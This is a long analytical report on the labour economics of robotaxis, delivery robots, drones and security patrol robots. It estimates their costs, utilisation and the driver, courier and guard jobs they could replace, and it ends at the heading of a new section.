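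A robotaxi can run day and night but replaces only about two drivers, because demand falls at night, charging takes time, and the car is empty for much of the day. If its trips average 16 minutes, it carries passengers for about 35 hours a week, or 21 percent of the time.

Supervision rules can greatly change these results. Under China's minimum of one remote officer for every three vehicles, 100 cars running around the clock would need 140 officers, nearly as many as the 167 drivers. Most of the labour saving depends on rules that let each remote worker supervise dozens of cars.

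At February's rate, 4,000 Waymo cars do the work of roughly 6,700 to 8,900 full-time drivers, or 3 to 4 percent of the country's 204,200 taxi-driver jobs. An equally busy fleet of 20,000 would do the work of at least 33,000 drivers, more than the 23,500 jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the occupation to gain by 2035. People would otherwise have made some of those trips by bus or not at all, so these figures are an upper limit on the work that robotaxis take over from drivers.

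### What a robotaxi mile costs

Waymo's February figures imply that each car drives about 70,000 miles a year. In California, its cars carried a passenger for only 52 percent of their miles from July to September, down from 59 percent in the previous quarter. At that rate, a typical car has about 36,400 paid miles a year to cover its costs.

Suppose the car costs $100,000 with its sensors and lasts five years, so it costs $20,000 a year. Electricity, tyres, repairs and insurance at 25 cents a mile add $17,500 a year. One support worker for every two cars, at $50,000 a year including taxes and benefits, adds $25,000 per car. The total is $62,500 a year, or $1.72 per paid mile.

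| Change to the example | Cost per paid mile |
|---|---:|
| None | $1.72 |
| Car costs $50,000 | $1.44 |
| Car costs $150,000 | $1.99 |
| 90 support workers per 100 cars | $2.27 |
| 70 percent of miles carry a passenger | $1.28 |
| Car drives half as many miles a year | $2.95 |

Keeping the car busy matters more than its price. Carrying passengers for 70 percent of its miles saves more than halving the price of the car, and halving the distance it drives costs more than any other change in the table. Cheaper vehicles still help, and in 2024 Baidu put the price of its RT6 robotaxi at about $28,000, although Americans can't simply buy Chinese cars at Chinese prices.

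Quartz puts the median cost of a ride with a human driver at $3.25 a mile. A driver who keeps 70 percent of that gets about $2.28, which has to cover the car, fuel and cleaning as well as the driver's time. The robotaxi in the example is 56 cents a mile cheaper.

The example leaves out depot rent, chargers, mapping, interest and software engineers, so it doesn't yet show cost parity. For a fleet of 4,000 cars, 56 cents per paid mile is about $82 million a year. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors early in 2026 and borrowed another $5 billion in the autumn, so $82 million is unlikely to cover its engineering and expansion. But once the company has paid for developing the software, it makes sense to add a car wherever the extra fares exceed the extra costs. On these assumptions, they already do in busy cities, but not in quiet ones.

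Robotaxi fares are weak evidence of what the rides cost to provide. Around the start of 2026, the average Waymo ride in the Bay Area cost $19.69, against $17.47 for Uber and $15.47 for Lyft, according to price data reported by The Rideshare Guy. Waymo's passengers were paying extra to travel without a driver, or at least didn't mind paying it, so the company had little reason to pass on any savings.

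### Whether platforms with human drivers keep an advantage

Tunay Tunca, Yi Xu and Daehoon Noh argue that robotaxi operators will find it hard to displace companies such as Uber. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business describes their research in *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026). Uber is a platform that connects passengers with drivers who own their cars and takes a cut of each fare. If demand rises, Uber can attract more drivers by offering them a larger share of the fare, whereas Waymo has to buy more cars.

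The difference matters most in a price war. When a robotaxi company enters a city with low fares, Uber has to match them, and both make less money. Uber has little invested in vehicles, so it can survive a bad year, while the robotaxi company still has to pay for its fleet. In the researchers' model, lower fares can also attract so many passengers that everyone waits longer. They conclude that platforms keep the advantage unless robotaxis become far cheaper to run, which they think hasn't happened.

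Waymo's summer results in California support part of this argument. Rides fell 3 percent from one quarter to the next while the fleet kept growing, and miles driven with no ride assigned rose by 50 percent. Hubbard suggests that the company may have had more cars than it needed, or may have been positioning them for new areas. In either case, Waymo paid for the empty miles, whereas on a ride-hailing platform much of that cost falls on drivers, who wait unpaid in cars they bought themselves.

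The best counterargument is that robotaxis may well become much cheaper. S&P Global projects that their rides will cost over 60 percent less than rides with a human driver, which would mean less than $1.30 a mile. The robotaxi in the example could reach that price only if it carried passengers for 70 percent of its miles and someone else paid for the engineers. A $50,000 car and fewer support workers would make that price much easier to reach. The projection is optimistic but not absurd, and if it is right, the researchers' condition for robotaxis to win may be met.

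An advantage for platforms does not necessarily protect drivers. Uber already offers Waymo's cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta, and Lyft services them in Nashville. A platform could survive for decades while machines did more and more of its driving. The argument does support a division of work in which robotaxis take the steady demand and human drivers cover Friday nights, stadium crowds and thinly populated suburbs. Drivers would keep some of their work, but it would be harder to earn a full-time income from it.

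### Trucks, buses and vans

Motorway driving looks easier than city driving because traffic flows one way, there are no pedestrians or junctions, and the lanes are wide. Driverless trucks could also spend more of the day on the road. A US truck driver may drive for at most 11 hours before resting for 10, so a 1,000-mile trip at 55 miles an hour takes one driver at least 28 hours. A driverless truck could finish it in about 18 hours.

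But a truck's mistakes can do more damage. A fully loaded truck travelling at 65 miles an hour has about 80 times the kinetic energy of a car at 30, and it needs well over 100 yards to stop. It can't simply stop in its lane when the software's confidence is low. The freeway ban should concern trucking companies because construction zones are just as common on freight routes. Losing freeway access would also hurt them more than robotaxi companies, which can still earn money in the city, because long-distance trucks have almost no other routes.

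Truck drivers also secure loads, check brakes, deal with warehouse staff and reverse into cramped loading bays. Companies can avoid having to automate some of these tasks by using driverless trucks between depots beside the motorway and human drivers on the local roads at each end. That would replace many of the long-distance jobs first and leave more of the short-distance ones, which let drivers sleep at home.

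Bus companies would save less per passenger than taxi companies by replacing drivers. A driver who costs $40 an hour adds $2 an hour for each of 20 bus passengers, while a lone taxi passenger pays for the whole driver. The saving would still be worthwhile, because wages are a large part of a transit agency's budget. But bus drivers also help wheelchair users board, answer questions and deal with fights, so an agency that removed the driver might have to put another employee on board. Small shuttles on fixed routes are more likely to go driverless first, since each driver serves only a few people.

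Unlike taxi passengers, parcels have to be carried to the door. A delivery driver who makes 150 stops a day and spends two minutes on each is out of the van for five hours. A self-driving van would let that person sort parcels between stops and might save some time on parking, but someone would still have to make the deliveries. The country's 983,300 light truck drivers are therefore much less exposed to self-driving software than their job title suggests.

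## Sidewalk robots and the work of couriers

Couriers who deliver restaurant meals also have to get from the street to the door, whereas customers have to come outside to meet a sidewalk robot. The robots can already make short trips to customers who are able to do this, and a growing number of cities allow them. They are much further from passing the cost test, mainly because each robot makes only a few deliveries a day.

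### One order, from kitchen to kerb

Yglesias (2026) reports in *Will Robots Finally Make Food Delivery Cheap?* that DoorDash, the largest US delivery app, has software that assigns each order to a human courier, a sidewalk robot, a road-going robot or a drone based on speed, cost and location. Couriers therefore get the orders that don't suit robots.

If a robot gets this order, a restaurant worker carries the bag outside and locks it in the compartment, which takes a minute or so. Loading costs much more if nobody at the restaurant will do it. In July 2026, DoorDash was reportedly offering couriers about $5 to drive to a restaurant and load an order into Dot, its road-going robot.

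The robot follows a stored map of the pavements. Rivière and Denain (2026) found in *Where Autonomy Works* that wheeled delivery robots travel at roughly 7 kilometres an hour. They also explain that moving around is easier than handling objects, because a robot that is ten centimetres off course can still cross a room but can't pick up a glass. Road crossings are harder than pavements because the robot has to read the signal, watch for turning cars and reach the ramp on the far side before the lights change.

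At some companies, remote staff do much of the driving. In August 2026, Coco, a Los Angeles company, had robots in Washington with "Human Operated" printed on their sides. In February, it had introduced a model that it intends to make fully autonomous.

Customers have to meet a delivery robot on the street and unlock its lid with a phone, while a courier can enter the building, climb the stairs and leave the order at the door. PYMNTS's *Physical AI’s Biggest Challenge Is the Last 50 Feet* notes that neither Dot nor the robots of Serve Robotics, an Uber spinoff, can climb stairs. Going down to the street is a small nuisance for many customers, but someone who orders in because of a broken leg needs a courier.

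Couriers can also collect orders from two restaurants and deliver both in one trip. They often do the shopping for grocery orders, finding the items, noticing when the coriander has wilted and messaging the customer about a substitute. If a robot makes the delivery, a shop employee has to do the shopping.

Serve reports that its robots complete 99.9 percent of their deliveries, which is good evidence that they reliably finish the trips they are given. The figure excludes orders that the apps never sent to a robot, so it gives little indication of how much of a courier's work robots could take over.

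### Easy to deploy, slow to replace anyone

A sidewalk robot can do far less damage than a car. One that weighs 45 kilograms with its load and travels at 6 kilometres an hour has about 60 joules of kinetic energy. A 2,300-kilogram robotaxi at 48 kilometres an hour has more than 3,000 times as much. The robot can also stop almost anywhere on the sidewalk while it waits for help. Developers could therefore start using robots with imperfect software and improve it during service. Starship Technologies, which pioneered these robots, has run a service in Milton Keynes, England, since 2018 (Hunt, 2026, *Starship Technologies May Expand Milton Keynes Delivery Robot Service Nationwide*). Waymo did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020.

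But the robot's low speed and weight also limit how much work it can take over. A robotaxi might earn $20 in 16 minutes and then pick up another passenger nearby. A sidewalk robot spends over half an hour on an order that the app might pay a courier $9 to deliver, and it has to return to a restaurant before it can earn more. It is also too slow to reach a customer five kilometres away before the food gets cold, which a courier on a scooter can do. The courier also costs the app nothing between orders.

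### How many robots are working

Serve's accounts are the clearest source because the company is publicly traded. Serve Robotics (2026) says it has deployed more than 2,000 robots, but an average of only 792 made deliveries each day from April to June 2026. Even that average includes indoor robots that carry supplies around hospitals, which Serve acquired when it bought Diligent Robotics early in the year.

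The company's quarterly results don't include a delivery count, but its revenue allows a rough upper estimate. Fleet services brought in $2.3 million that quarter, and nearly half of food-delivery revenue came from advertising on the robots. Delivery fees therefore came to about $1.2 million at most, or $16 per active robot per day. That would cover about three deliveries per robot per day if the apps paid $5 each, or about five if they paid $3.

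Starship's totals imply something similar. By October 2025, it had more than 2,700 robots in over 270 locations in seven countries and had made nine million deliveries. The last million took about six months, which works out to two to three deliveries per robot per day.

| Operator | Robots announced | In daily use | Deliveries per robot per day | Latest quarterly results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve | More than 2,000 | 792, including hospital robots | About 3 to 5 (estimate) | Revenue $2.8 million, loss $59.2 million |
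| Starship | More than 2,700 in October 2025 | Not disclosed | 2 to 3 (estimate) | Private company |
| Coco | "Thousands" planned by the end of 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Private company |

At three deliveries each, Serve's active robots make about 2,400 deliveries a day. A courier who completes two an hour would need 1,200 hours to make that many, so the fleet does the work of about 210 full-time couriers across all its cities. DoorDash alone handled about 8.4 million orders a day in the third quarter of 2025. The bank Barclays, whose research Yglesias cites, estimates that robots and other autonomous machines make under 1 percent of food deliveries worldwide and expects their share to reach about 10 percent by 2035.

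Serve's forecasts are a good reason to ignore fleet and revenue targets. In November 2025, the company projected that revenue would grow tenfold in 2026 (Serve Robotics, 2025). In July 2026, analysts still expected $26 million for the year, up from $2.7 million in 2025 (S&P Global, 2026). A month later, Serve cut its forecast to $9–10 million, and it has since raised it to $12 million (Sanders, 2026). That would still be more than four times the 2025 figure, though some of the growth comes from the hospital business Serve bought.

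Serve Robotics' deliveries through Uber Eats fell in the second quarter of 2026 after growing for 17 quarters in a row. Uber sold its whole stake in Serve that quarter, and Serve learned of the sale from Uber's regulatory filing, according to The American Bazaar's *Uber sells entire stake in Serve Robotics, citing 'different goals'* (2026). Their contract ends in 2027, and media reports say the companies will not renew it. On its earnings call, Serve Robotics (2026) said demand from customers and restaurants was steady and blamed the drop on changes in how the two companies worked together, which it said left robots idle. Serve has an obvious interest in that explanation. Whether or not it is right, a robot company that depends on another company's app can lose work even if its robots are improving.

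Serve has replaced some of the lost work. CFi.CN's *Serve Robotics携手Grubhub拓展机器人配送* (2026) describes a deal with the delivery app Grubhub covering nearly 200 restaurants in Los Angeles, where Serve has 500 robots in 40 neighbourhoods. Sanders reports that daily deliveries through DoorDash and Grubhub more than tripled between the end of June and the end of September. But total revenue fell from $3.2 million to $2.8 million. In the first nine months of 2026, Serve lost about $172 million on revenue of about $9 million.

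In Asia, the most productive delivery robots carry parcels. Alibaba's campus robot in China, Xiaomanlü, holds about 50 parcels, and the company has said it can deliver up to 500 a day. That figure is its capacity, and actual deliveries may be lower, but even 50 a day would be ten times Serve's probable rate. Parcels don't go cold, so one trip can serve a whole dormitory. Robots that carry meals are less common, although *שליחות קטלנית 2026* (וולמן, 2026) describes delivery robots as a hit in China, Japan and South Korea. Chinese meal couriers typically earn about a dollar or less per order, so replacing them with robots would save very little.

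### How many deliveries a robot has to make

The cost of a delivery depends on the robot's daily cost and the number of deliveries it makes:

**cost per delivery = (robot and upkeep + field crew + remote staff, per day) ÷ deliveries per day**

If a robot costs $20,000 and lasts four years, and repairs, insurance, charging and mobile data cost another $5,000 a year, the total is about $27 a day. The $20,000 price is plausible, since Serve owns $50.5 million of property and equipment in total, or about $25,000 per deployed robot. If one field worker earning $25 an hour rescues, cleans and moves 20 robots, that adds $15 per robot for a 12-hour day. Twelve hours is realistic, since Serve's active robots were available for an average of 12.4 hours a day. A remote worker at the same wage adds $300 a day, divided by the number of robots that person looks after.

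Barclays estimates that an autonomous delivery costs $5 to $7 in places with expensive labour, $3 to $4 less than one by a human courier. A courier therefore costs roughly $9 an order there.

| Robots per remote worker | Cost at 3 deliveries a day | At 10 | At 20 | Deliveries a day to match a $9 courier |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $114 | $34 | $17 | 38 |
| 3 | $47 | $14 | $7.10 | 16 |
| 10 | $24 | $7.20 | $3.60 | 8 |
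| 30 | $17 | $5.20 | $2.60 | 6 |

With ten robots per remote worker, a robot has to make eight deliveries a day to cost the same as a courier, but it probably makes two to five. On these assumptions, Barclays's estimate of $5 to $7 would require 10 to 14 deliveries a day, so it seems to be for a much busier fleet than Serve's or Starship's.

A one-kilometre trip at an average of 5 kilometres an hour takes 12 minutes each way, and loading and handover might take another 12, for a total of 36 minutes. A robot could make 20 such trips in 12 hours if orders arrived evenly. But most people want hot food at lunch or dinner, and in five busy hours the robot has time for only eight deliveries, the number it needs to break even. To reach that number, it would have to go straight from one order to the next during those hours or find other work in the afternoon. This is probably why Serve has added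 groceries and a laundry service to its restaurant deliveries.

Some apps spend less than $9 per delivery on couriers because customers' tips make up part of the couriers' pay. If the app pays only $5, the robot has to make 14 or 15 deliveries to break even. At $9, halving the robot's purchase price lowers the break-even point only from eight deliveries to a little over seven.

The location of the remote staff matters more. In 2019, students at Berkeley learned that people in Colombia were driving the campus's Kiwibot robots for about $2 an hour. If such a driver costs $2.50 an hour with overheads, giving every robot its own driver costs the same per robot as having one worker at $25 an hour look after ten. A company can therefore undercut local couriers by moving the job to a country with lower wages, with hardly any automation.

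Serve's actual costs are much higher than those in the example. It spent $12.0 million providing its services from April to June, or about $167 per active robot per day. At that cost, a robot needs 18 or 19 deliveries a day to match a courier who costs $9 per delivery, which is close to the most it could physically make. The $12.0 million includes the hospital robots and the software business, so the cost of a street robot may be lower. Costs are also falling. Sanders reports savings of about $1 million a quarter and robots that are 13 percent faster. In Miami, Serve has begun using existing car parks as small depots, which should cut the cost of looking after the robots.

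Robots can earn advertising income that couriers can't easily match. If advertising brings in as much as delivery fees do, about $16 a day, the example robot needs six or seven deliveries instead of eight. But a city probably has a limited number of advertisers who want space on delivery robots, so income per robot may drop as fleets grow.

Sidewalk robots can reduce couriers' hourly earnings even before the robots are cheaper than couriers on average. The apps give robots the short trips with a single bag and an easy handover, which are also among the quickest for couriers. A larger share of the remaining orders involves heavy bags, locked lobbies or top-floor flats. If pay per order stays the same while the average order takes longer, couriers earn less per hour.

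### Why campuses came first

Starship's campus service at George Mason University in Virginia opened in January 2019 with about 25 robots and a delivery fee of $1.99. A university campus suits sidewalk robots well because thousands of customers live within a kilometre of the kitchens, the paths are wide and have ramps, and there is little traffic. The company negotiates with one landowner and one catering firm instead of a city council and 200 restaurants. Students are also willing to come downstairs to collect food late at night.

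Dense cities offer more orders, but delivery bikes, café tables, building sites and kerbs without ramps make many of them hard for sidewalk robots to get around. In a trial of Kiwibots described by Streetsblog (2022), robots in San José got stuck or tipped over at obstacles. Drivers hit several, and the researchers found a crossing with too short a walk signal and an inaccessible traffic island. Nico Larco, one of the researchers, concluded that the robots need a walkable city.

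In June 2026, Starship decided to move all 1,200 of its robots from more than 60 college campuses to cities, according to King (2026), in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*. Starship Technologies (2026) described this as a shift towards supermarket chains and hot food in Europe and the United States. Low utilisation probably played a part, since campuses are nearly empty for several months of the year. Supermarkets are open all year, and their staff already pick and pack online orders. Many of those orders can also wait until the afternoon, when robots that deliver meals have little to do.

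The campus years are therefore weak evidence that the robots can make money. But Starship made millions of deliveries in those years, and that experience should make its move to cities safer.

### Collisions, vandalism and closed programmes

Sidewalk robots rarely injure anyone seriously, but they share pavements with people who never agreed to have them there. In September 2024, a Starship robot knocked over an Arizona State University employee. A year later, a Serve robot collided with a man on a mobility scooter in West Hollywood after cutting across his path. In January 2026, a train in Miami destroyed a Coco robot that had stopped on the tracks. In *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*, McClure (2026) blames much of the trouble on robots that don't understand the rules of the road or the pavement.

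Nobody can say how safe these robots are compared with couriers on electric bikes, who also hit pedestrians, because there are no reliable counts of miles and injuries across operators. Injury counts would also leave out most cases where a robot blocks the pavement, such as the obstructed wheelchair ramp in Pittsburgh.

People also attack the robots. Starship's service in Sheffield, England, ended in the late summer of 2026 after about five months. *Повстання проти машин* (Тітаренко, 2026) attributes this to vandalism and to residents' fears about cameras and jobs. Starship says the trial finished on schedule (*«Убирайтесь с нашей улицы»*, iXBT, 2026). Both could be true, since a company is less likely to extend a trial if people keep damaging its machines. A robot that works alone is easy to attack, and losing even one every four months from a fleet of 20 would add about $8 to each robot's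 daily cost.

Two of the largest delivery companies in the United States tried sidewalk robots and stopped. Amazon began testing Scout, a six-wheeled parcel robot, near Seattle in 2019, with an employee walking beside it. It ended the field tests in October 2022, saying that parts of the programme did not meet customers' needs. That same month, FedEx dropped Roxo, a taller robot that could climb some kerbs and steps, to concentrate on projects that would bring returns sooner. Both companies already had vans that each deliver well over a hundred parcels a day, and a robot carrying one or a few at a time could hardly beat that. Amazon returned to delivery robots in March 2026, when it bought Rivr, a Swiss company whose robots have wheels on four legs. It plans to test them as helpers for its delivery workers on the way to the door.

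New services are still opening. Washington's transport department issued permits to Serve and Coco in July 2026, and the app Deliveroo plans to use robots in five UK cities. TechRadar's *Deliveroo says its first robot deliveries will hit 5 UK cities soon* reports that human riders will still handle most of its orders.

### Drones and robot vans

Delivery drones compete with sidewalk robots for some orders but suit different neighbourhoods. They fly over traffic, so they are much faster and can serve customers several miles away. Most lower the package on a cable or drop it in a yard, which works for a suburban house but not for a sixth-floor apartment. Rivière and Denain report that Wing, a sister company of Waymo, delivers for DoorDash in Charlotte, and that Zipline flies around Dallas. Both places have plenty of spread-out housing that sidewalk robots can't cover.

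Weight is the main limit on delivery drones. Wing's standard drone carries about 2.5 pounds, enough for a burrito and a drink but not a family's groceries, and Zipline's carries about 8. Drone accidents can also be more serious than those involving sidewalk robots. In October 2025, two Amazon drones hit a construction crane in Arizona. Zipline had still made more than two million deliveries by January 2026, many of them medical supplies flown to clinics in Africa that would otherwise have required a long drive. In the suburbs, drones mostly threaten couriers who drive, and they are likely to take over the longest trips with the lightest orders first.

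In China, the food-delivery company Meituan had completed more than 450,000 drone orders by the end of 2024. Its human couriers deliver tens of millions of orders every day.

Robot vans carry more than sidewalk robots but need to drive safely among cars. DoorDash's Dot is a small version that travels at up to 20 miles an hour on roads and in bike lanes, so it can cover suburban distances, but it still stops outside the building. The American company Nuro built a larger vehicle with no room for a driver and tested it with supermarkets and pizza chains. In 2024, Nuro turned to licensing its self-driving software to other companies.

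China has gone much further with driverless vans. One manufacturer, Neolix, had delivered more than 10,000 by late 2025. Express companies use many of them to take parcels from sorting centres to neighbourhood collection points, where staff unload a whole van at once. The vans don't have to climb stairs or cope with a lunchtime rush, and one trip replaces an hour or more of a driver's work. They are a more immediate threat to drivers who carry parcels between depots than sidewalk robots are to meal couriers.

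## Security robots and the work of guards

Knightscope, the best-known American maker of patrol robots, earns little more from them than it did in 2021, and in 2026 it bought a company that supplies human guards. This is surprising because guards seem like they should be among the first service workers to lose hours to robots. Demand for guarding is steady, unlike demand for meal delivery, and patrol robots on private land rarely need a permit.

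Part of the reason is that patrolling is only one piece of the job.

| Part of the job | What a patrol robot does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Records video and flags people, number plates and heat | Decide whether anything is wrong |
| Patrolling | Covers flat ground on a route | Climb stairs, open doors, try locks |
| Reporting | Stores time-stamped video | Explain what happened, testify |
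| Controlling entry | Reads number plates | Check badges and bags, question visitors |
| Deterring | Is visible and plays warnings | Deter people who ignore a machine |
| Intervening | Carries a remote worker's voice | Everything physical |

### From the patrol route to the control room

Knightscope's main outdoor robot, the K5, is five feet tall and weighs about 400 pounds. Installers map the site and mark the area where it may move. According to Knightscope's *Form 10-K* for 2022, lasers and ultrasonic sensors help the robot avoid obstacles, while a motion sensor and counters on the wheels track its movement. It can follow a set route or patrol at random. After two or three hours, it drives to a charging station and charges for at least 20 minutes, still recording, before it sets off again.

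If the software detects somebody on a loading dock at 2 a.m., it sends an alert to a control room. A person there opens the live video and decides whether to ignore the alert, speak through the robot's intercom, send a guard or call the police. Clients without a control room can pay Knightscope to do this remotely.

A person is still needed to make that decision because most alerts are harmless. Suppose 1,000 legitimate visitors pass the robot each night and one intruder passes each week. If the software wrongly flags 2 percent of the visitors, it produces 140 false alerts for every intruder. Better AI models can filter out more of these false alerts, and one remote worker can cover many sites, so this part of the work will probably shrink long before it disappears.

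A security robot is of little use unless someone has properly arranged for people to respond to its alerts. In 2019, a woman in Huntington Park, California, pressed the emergency button on a K5 robot to report a fight. The button was not yet connected to the police, and the robot told her to step out of the way.

### The Times Square trial

New York's police department ran the most prominent trial of a patrol robot. In April 2023, it announced a seven-month pilot in the Times Square subway station, with a person accompanying the robot at first (Fortune, 2023). The robot, a K5, started work that September and patrolled overnight (Audacy, *NYPD robot ends patrol of Times Square subway station*). It recorded video but no sound, moved at up to 3 miles an hour and could not climb stairs (Popular Science, *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*).

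Two officers had to stay with the robot at all times. Police1 reports that Mayor Eric Adams said they were there to prevent vandalism and would leave once the pilot ended. The robot was withdrawn instead. A spokesperson for the mayor's office said it had been in storage since early December, while Fox News' *‘Kind of scary’* dates its retirement to January 2024. The department said only that the pilot was complete.

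Adams repeatedly cited the rental price of $9 an hour. The department paid $12,250, which buys 1,361 hours at that rate, or 57 days of continuous use. But the robot patrolled only from midnight to 6 a.m. Each hour of patrol cost about $28 if it worked every night from late September until early December, or about $16 if it continued through January.

The officers cost much more. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary*, from a student project on Knightscope's robots, puts the cost of a police officer at $50 to $150 an hour. By that estimate, the two officers added at least $100 to each hour of patrol. The trial could not show whether the robot itself deterred anyone, because it used only one robot, in one station, with two officers beside it.

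### Why the rental price misleads

A guard on the median wage of $18.28 an hour costs an employer about $24 an hour if taxes, insurance and benefits add 30 percent. A security contractor also adds its overheads and profit. The total is $25 to $65 an hour, according to the Carnegie Mellon project. The upper figure looks like it comes from sales material, so $25 is a safer basis for comparison.

A guard post staffed around the clock at $25 an hour costs $219,000 a year. Renting a robot for the same hours at $9 an hour costs $79,000. The client saves the $140,000 difference only if the robot replaces every guard hour.

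| Cover at a site with one round-the-clock post | Yearly cost |
|---|---:|
| Guard only | $219,000 |
| Robot as well as the guard | $298,000 |
| Robot replaces the guard for 8 hours a day | $225,000 |
| Robot replaces the guard for 12 hours a day | $188,000 |
| Robot only, with nobody to respond | $79,000 |

The robot has to cut about 8.6 guard hours a day to pay for itself. That is more plausible at a site with four guards per shift, where three could still respond to incidents if one were removed, than at a site with one guard per shift.

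Some leases are much cheaper. San Antonio's airport tried a Knightscope robot for a month in 2024 and could have kept it for $21,000 a year, or $2.40 an hour. At that price, the robot would have had to save only 2.3 guard hours a day to cover its cost. The airport turned it down because of its capability rather than its cost. According to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, the robot struggled to scan badges, communicate and find its way around, and did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded.

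### How many robots are working

Knightscope rents out its robots, usually on 12-month contracts, so its robot revenue is a reasonable guide to how many are in use. The figures below come from its filings, some of them as compiled in edgar.tools' *Knightscope, Inc*.

| Period | Total revenue | Revenue from robots | Net loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2021 | About $3 million | About $3 million | $44 million |
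| 2023 | $12.8 million | $4.2 million | $22 million |
| 2024 | $10.8 million | $4.3 million | $32 million |
| January to March 2026 | $6.0 million | $1.0 million | $10.3 million |

Most of Knightscope's growth came from businesses other than robots. It bought a maker of emergency phones in October 2022 and the guard company Event Risk in February 2026. Knightscope (2026) reports that the guard business brought in $2.4 million in little more than a month, while robot revenue for the whole quarter fell 19 percent from a year earlier.

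In *Force For Good*, a letter to shareholders, Knightscope's chief executive, Li (2026), counts more than 10,000 "Machines & Agents" in the company's network. That total includes human guards and presumably the emergency phones, which already numbered more than 7,000 in 2022. The revenue from early 2026 would correspond to about 50 robots if each earned the New York price around the clock, or about 180 at the San Antonio price. Some of these are stationary towers, which Knightscope classes as robots.

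Li also reports 4.4 million hours of autonomous operation. The country's 1.28 million guards work more hours than that in a single day.

The rental price may not cover the cost of providing the service. Knightscope's *Form 10-Q* (2025) reports that the company spent $3.5 million to earn $1.9 million from services from July to September 2025. Even without a $0.6 million write-off of obsolete parts, it spent about $1.50 for every dollar earned. If robots were typical of that business, an hour rented for $9 would cost nearly $14 to provide. That is still less than a guard costs, but investors are covering the shortfall.

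They may not do so for much longer. Knightscope lost about $36 million in the first nine months of 2026 and ended September with $6.8 million in cash. On December 2, Knightscope (2026) announced plans to cut its operating cash costs by about $24 million a year. The company has also started making the K7, a four-wheeled robot for rougher ground, which could revive robot sales if it proves more useful than the K5.

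Other makers have moved away from patrol robots. Cobalt Robotics built an indoor robot for offices, with a screen through which remote staff could talk to people. It later renamed itself Cobalt AI and turned to software that sorts alarms for control rooms. Robotic Assistance Devices had revenue of about $6 million in the year to February 2025, mostly from stationary devices. Three Daxbot robots patrolled a car park in Salem, Oregon, until April 2026. The company now uses robots to survey pavements for wheelchair access.

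Robot dogs can go places wheeled robots can't. Boston Dynamics put its four-legged Spot on sale in 2020 for $74,500 and had about 2,000 in use by 2025, but most inspect industrial sites. Two World Cup stadiums used the company's dogs for security in 2026. A recent US ban on importing mobile robots may help American makers, though it also keeps out cheaper Chinese robots.

Proof News, in an investigation published with 404 Media, found at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. These figures probably overstate the failure rate, since cancellations by cities are more likely to be reported than renewals by warehouses. The New York police ended a robot-dog lease in 2021 after a public outcry, then bought two robot dogs in 2023 for about $750,000. The purchase is good evidence that the department found them useful, though for dangerous incidents such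 as hostage-takings rather than routine patrols.

Knightscope (2026) reported about $27 million in renewals, bookings and awards across 109 contracts since May, but this total is hard to interpret as evidence of renewals. It is more than six times the company's robot revenue for all of 2024, so most of it must be for guards and other products.

### Do the robots reduce crime?

Knightscope has publicised a 46 percent fall in crime reports after its robot began patrolling the park in Huntington Park. A before-and-after comparison at one site is weak evidence, because crime there might have fallen without the robot, especially since places often buy security after an unusually bad year.

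The effect of security robots is hard to measure. In Salem, a police sergeant told Proof News that complaints about the car park were "drastically down" after the robots had gone, but he could not tell whether the cause was new traffic-calming devices or a lingering effect of the patrols. In Dublin, Ohio, a K5 patrolled a park for less than ten months without identifying a crime or leading to an arrest or ticket, and the city ended the pilot early. The robot may have missed crimes or deterred them, or the park may have little crime.

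In a sound test, researchers would place robots at randomly chosen sites within a large group of similar ones. They would count crimes that victims report, because a robot's cameras can raise the number of recorded incidents even when crime hasn't changed. They would also check whether offenders had moved to nearby streets, and compare the robot with a guard or fixed cameras of the same cost.

The test would have to be fairly large, because a site with 20 thefts a year can easily have 16 the next year by chance. Researchers would need about 18 sites with robots and 18 without for a full year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop of that size. Eighteen is nearly as many robot sites as Proof News found in more than a decade.

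Ariel, Bland and Sutherland (2017) ran a randomised trial of extra patrols by human guards at railway stations in south-west England. Victims reported 16 percent fewer crimes at the stations with extra patrols. There is no comparable result for patrol robots, so a buyer has little reason to assume that robots deter crime as well as guards do.

### Cameras that stay where they are

Fixed cameras with remote monitoring can take over a guard's watching without a mobile robot. A robot travelling at 3 miles an hour on a 1.5-mile route passes each point once every half hour. If it has a useful view of a doorway for one minute per lap, the doorway is out of view for the other 29, while a working camera above the door covers it continuously.

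Cameras are also likely to be cheaper. Suppose a site needs 20 cameras that cost $2,000 each to buy and install, last five years and need $200 a year each for software. The cameras would cost $12,000 a year. A remote worker who costs $30 an hour and covers 20 sites would add $13,000, for a total of $25,000. With the same remote cover, the $9-an-hour robot would cost $92,000 a year. The San Antonio robot would cost $34,000, but it would see only one part of the site at a time.

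Knightscope argues that cameras are not its competitors because they have no physical presence and mostly provide evidence after an event. The second point is out of date, since current systems can send live alerts and let a remote worker speak through a loudspeaker. Robots do have a physical presence that cameras lack, but nobody has shown how much crime it prevents. The evidence for cameras is stronger. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019) reviewed 40 years of studies and found 13 percent less crime where cameras operated than in comparison areas. The effect was strongest in car parks, which are among the main places patrol robots work.

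The security industry is already combining guards with remote monitoring. Knightscope (2026) describes a new platform that coordinates robots, stationary devices, guards and remote monitoring. Securitas, one of the world's largest guard companies, gets about a third of its sales from technology and solutions, though this includes alarm systems that don't replace guards. Such sales figures show that remote monitoring is a substantial business, but they don't measure how many guard hours clients have stopped buying.

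The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.13 million guards in May 2019 and 1.28 million in May 2025, an increase of 14 percent, while total employment grew by about 6 percent. The bureau doesn't design this survey for comparisons over time, but guards clearly haven't become scarce. Their numbers might have grown faster without cameras, though cameras can also create work for guards, because somebody has to respond to the alerts.

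There are too few robots to have affected these totals either way. Cameras could reduce guard hours without causing visible layoffs, because a contractor can close a night post and move its guard to a vacancy elsewhere. The most vulnerable posts are overnight ones at fenced sites, such as building sites and storage yards, where the guard mainly watches and calls the police. A camera on a pole is more likely than a robot to take over that work. Guards in hospital emergency departments, who often have to calm or restrain people, are much harder to replace with either.

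## General-purpose robots in cleaning, kitchens, hotels and care

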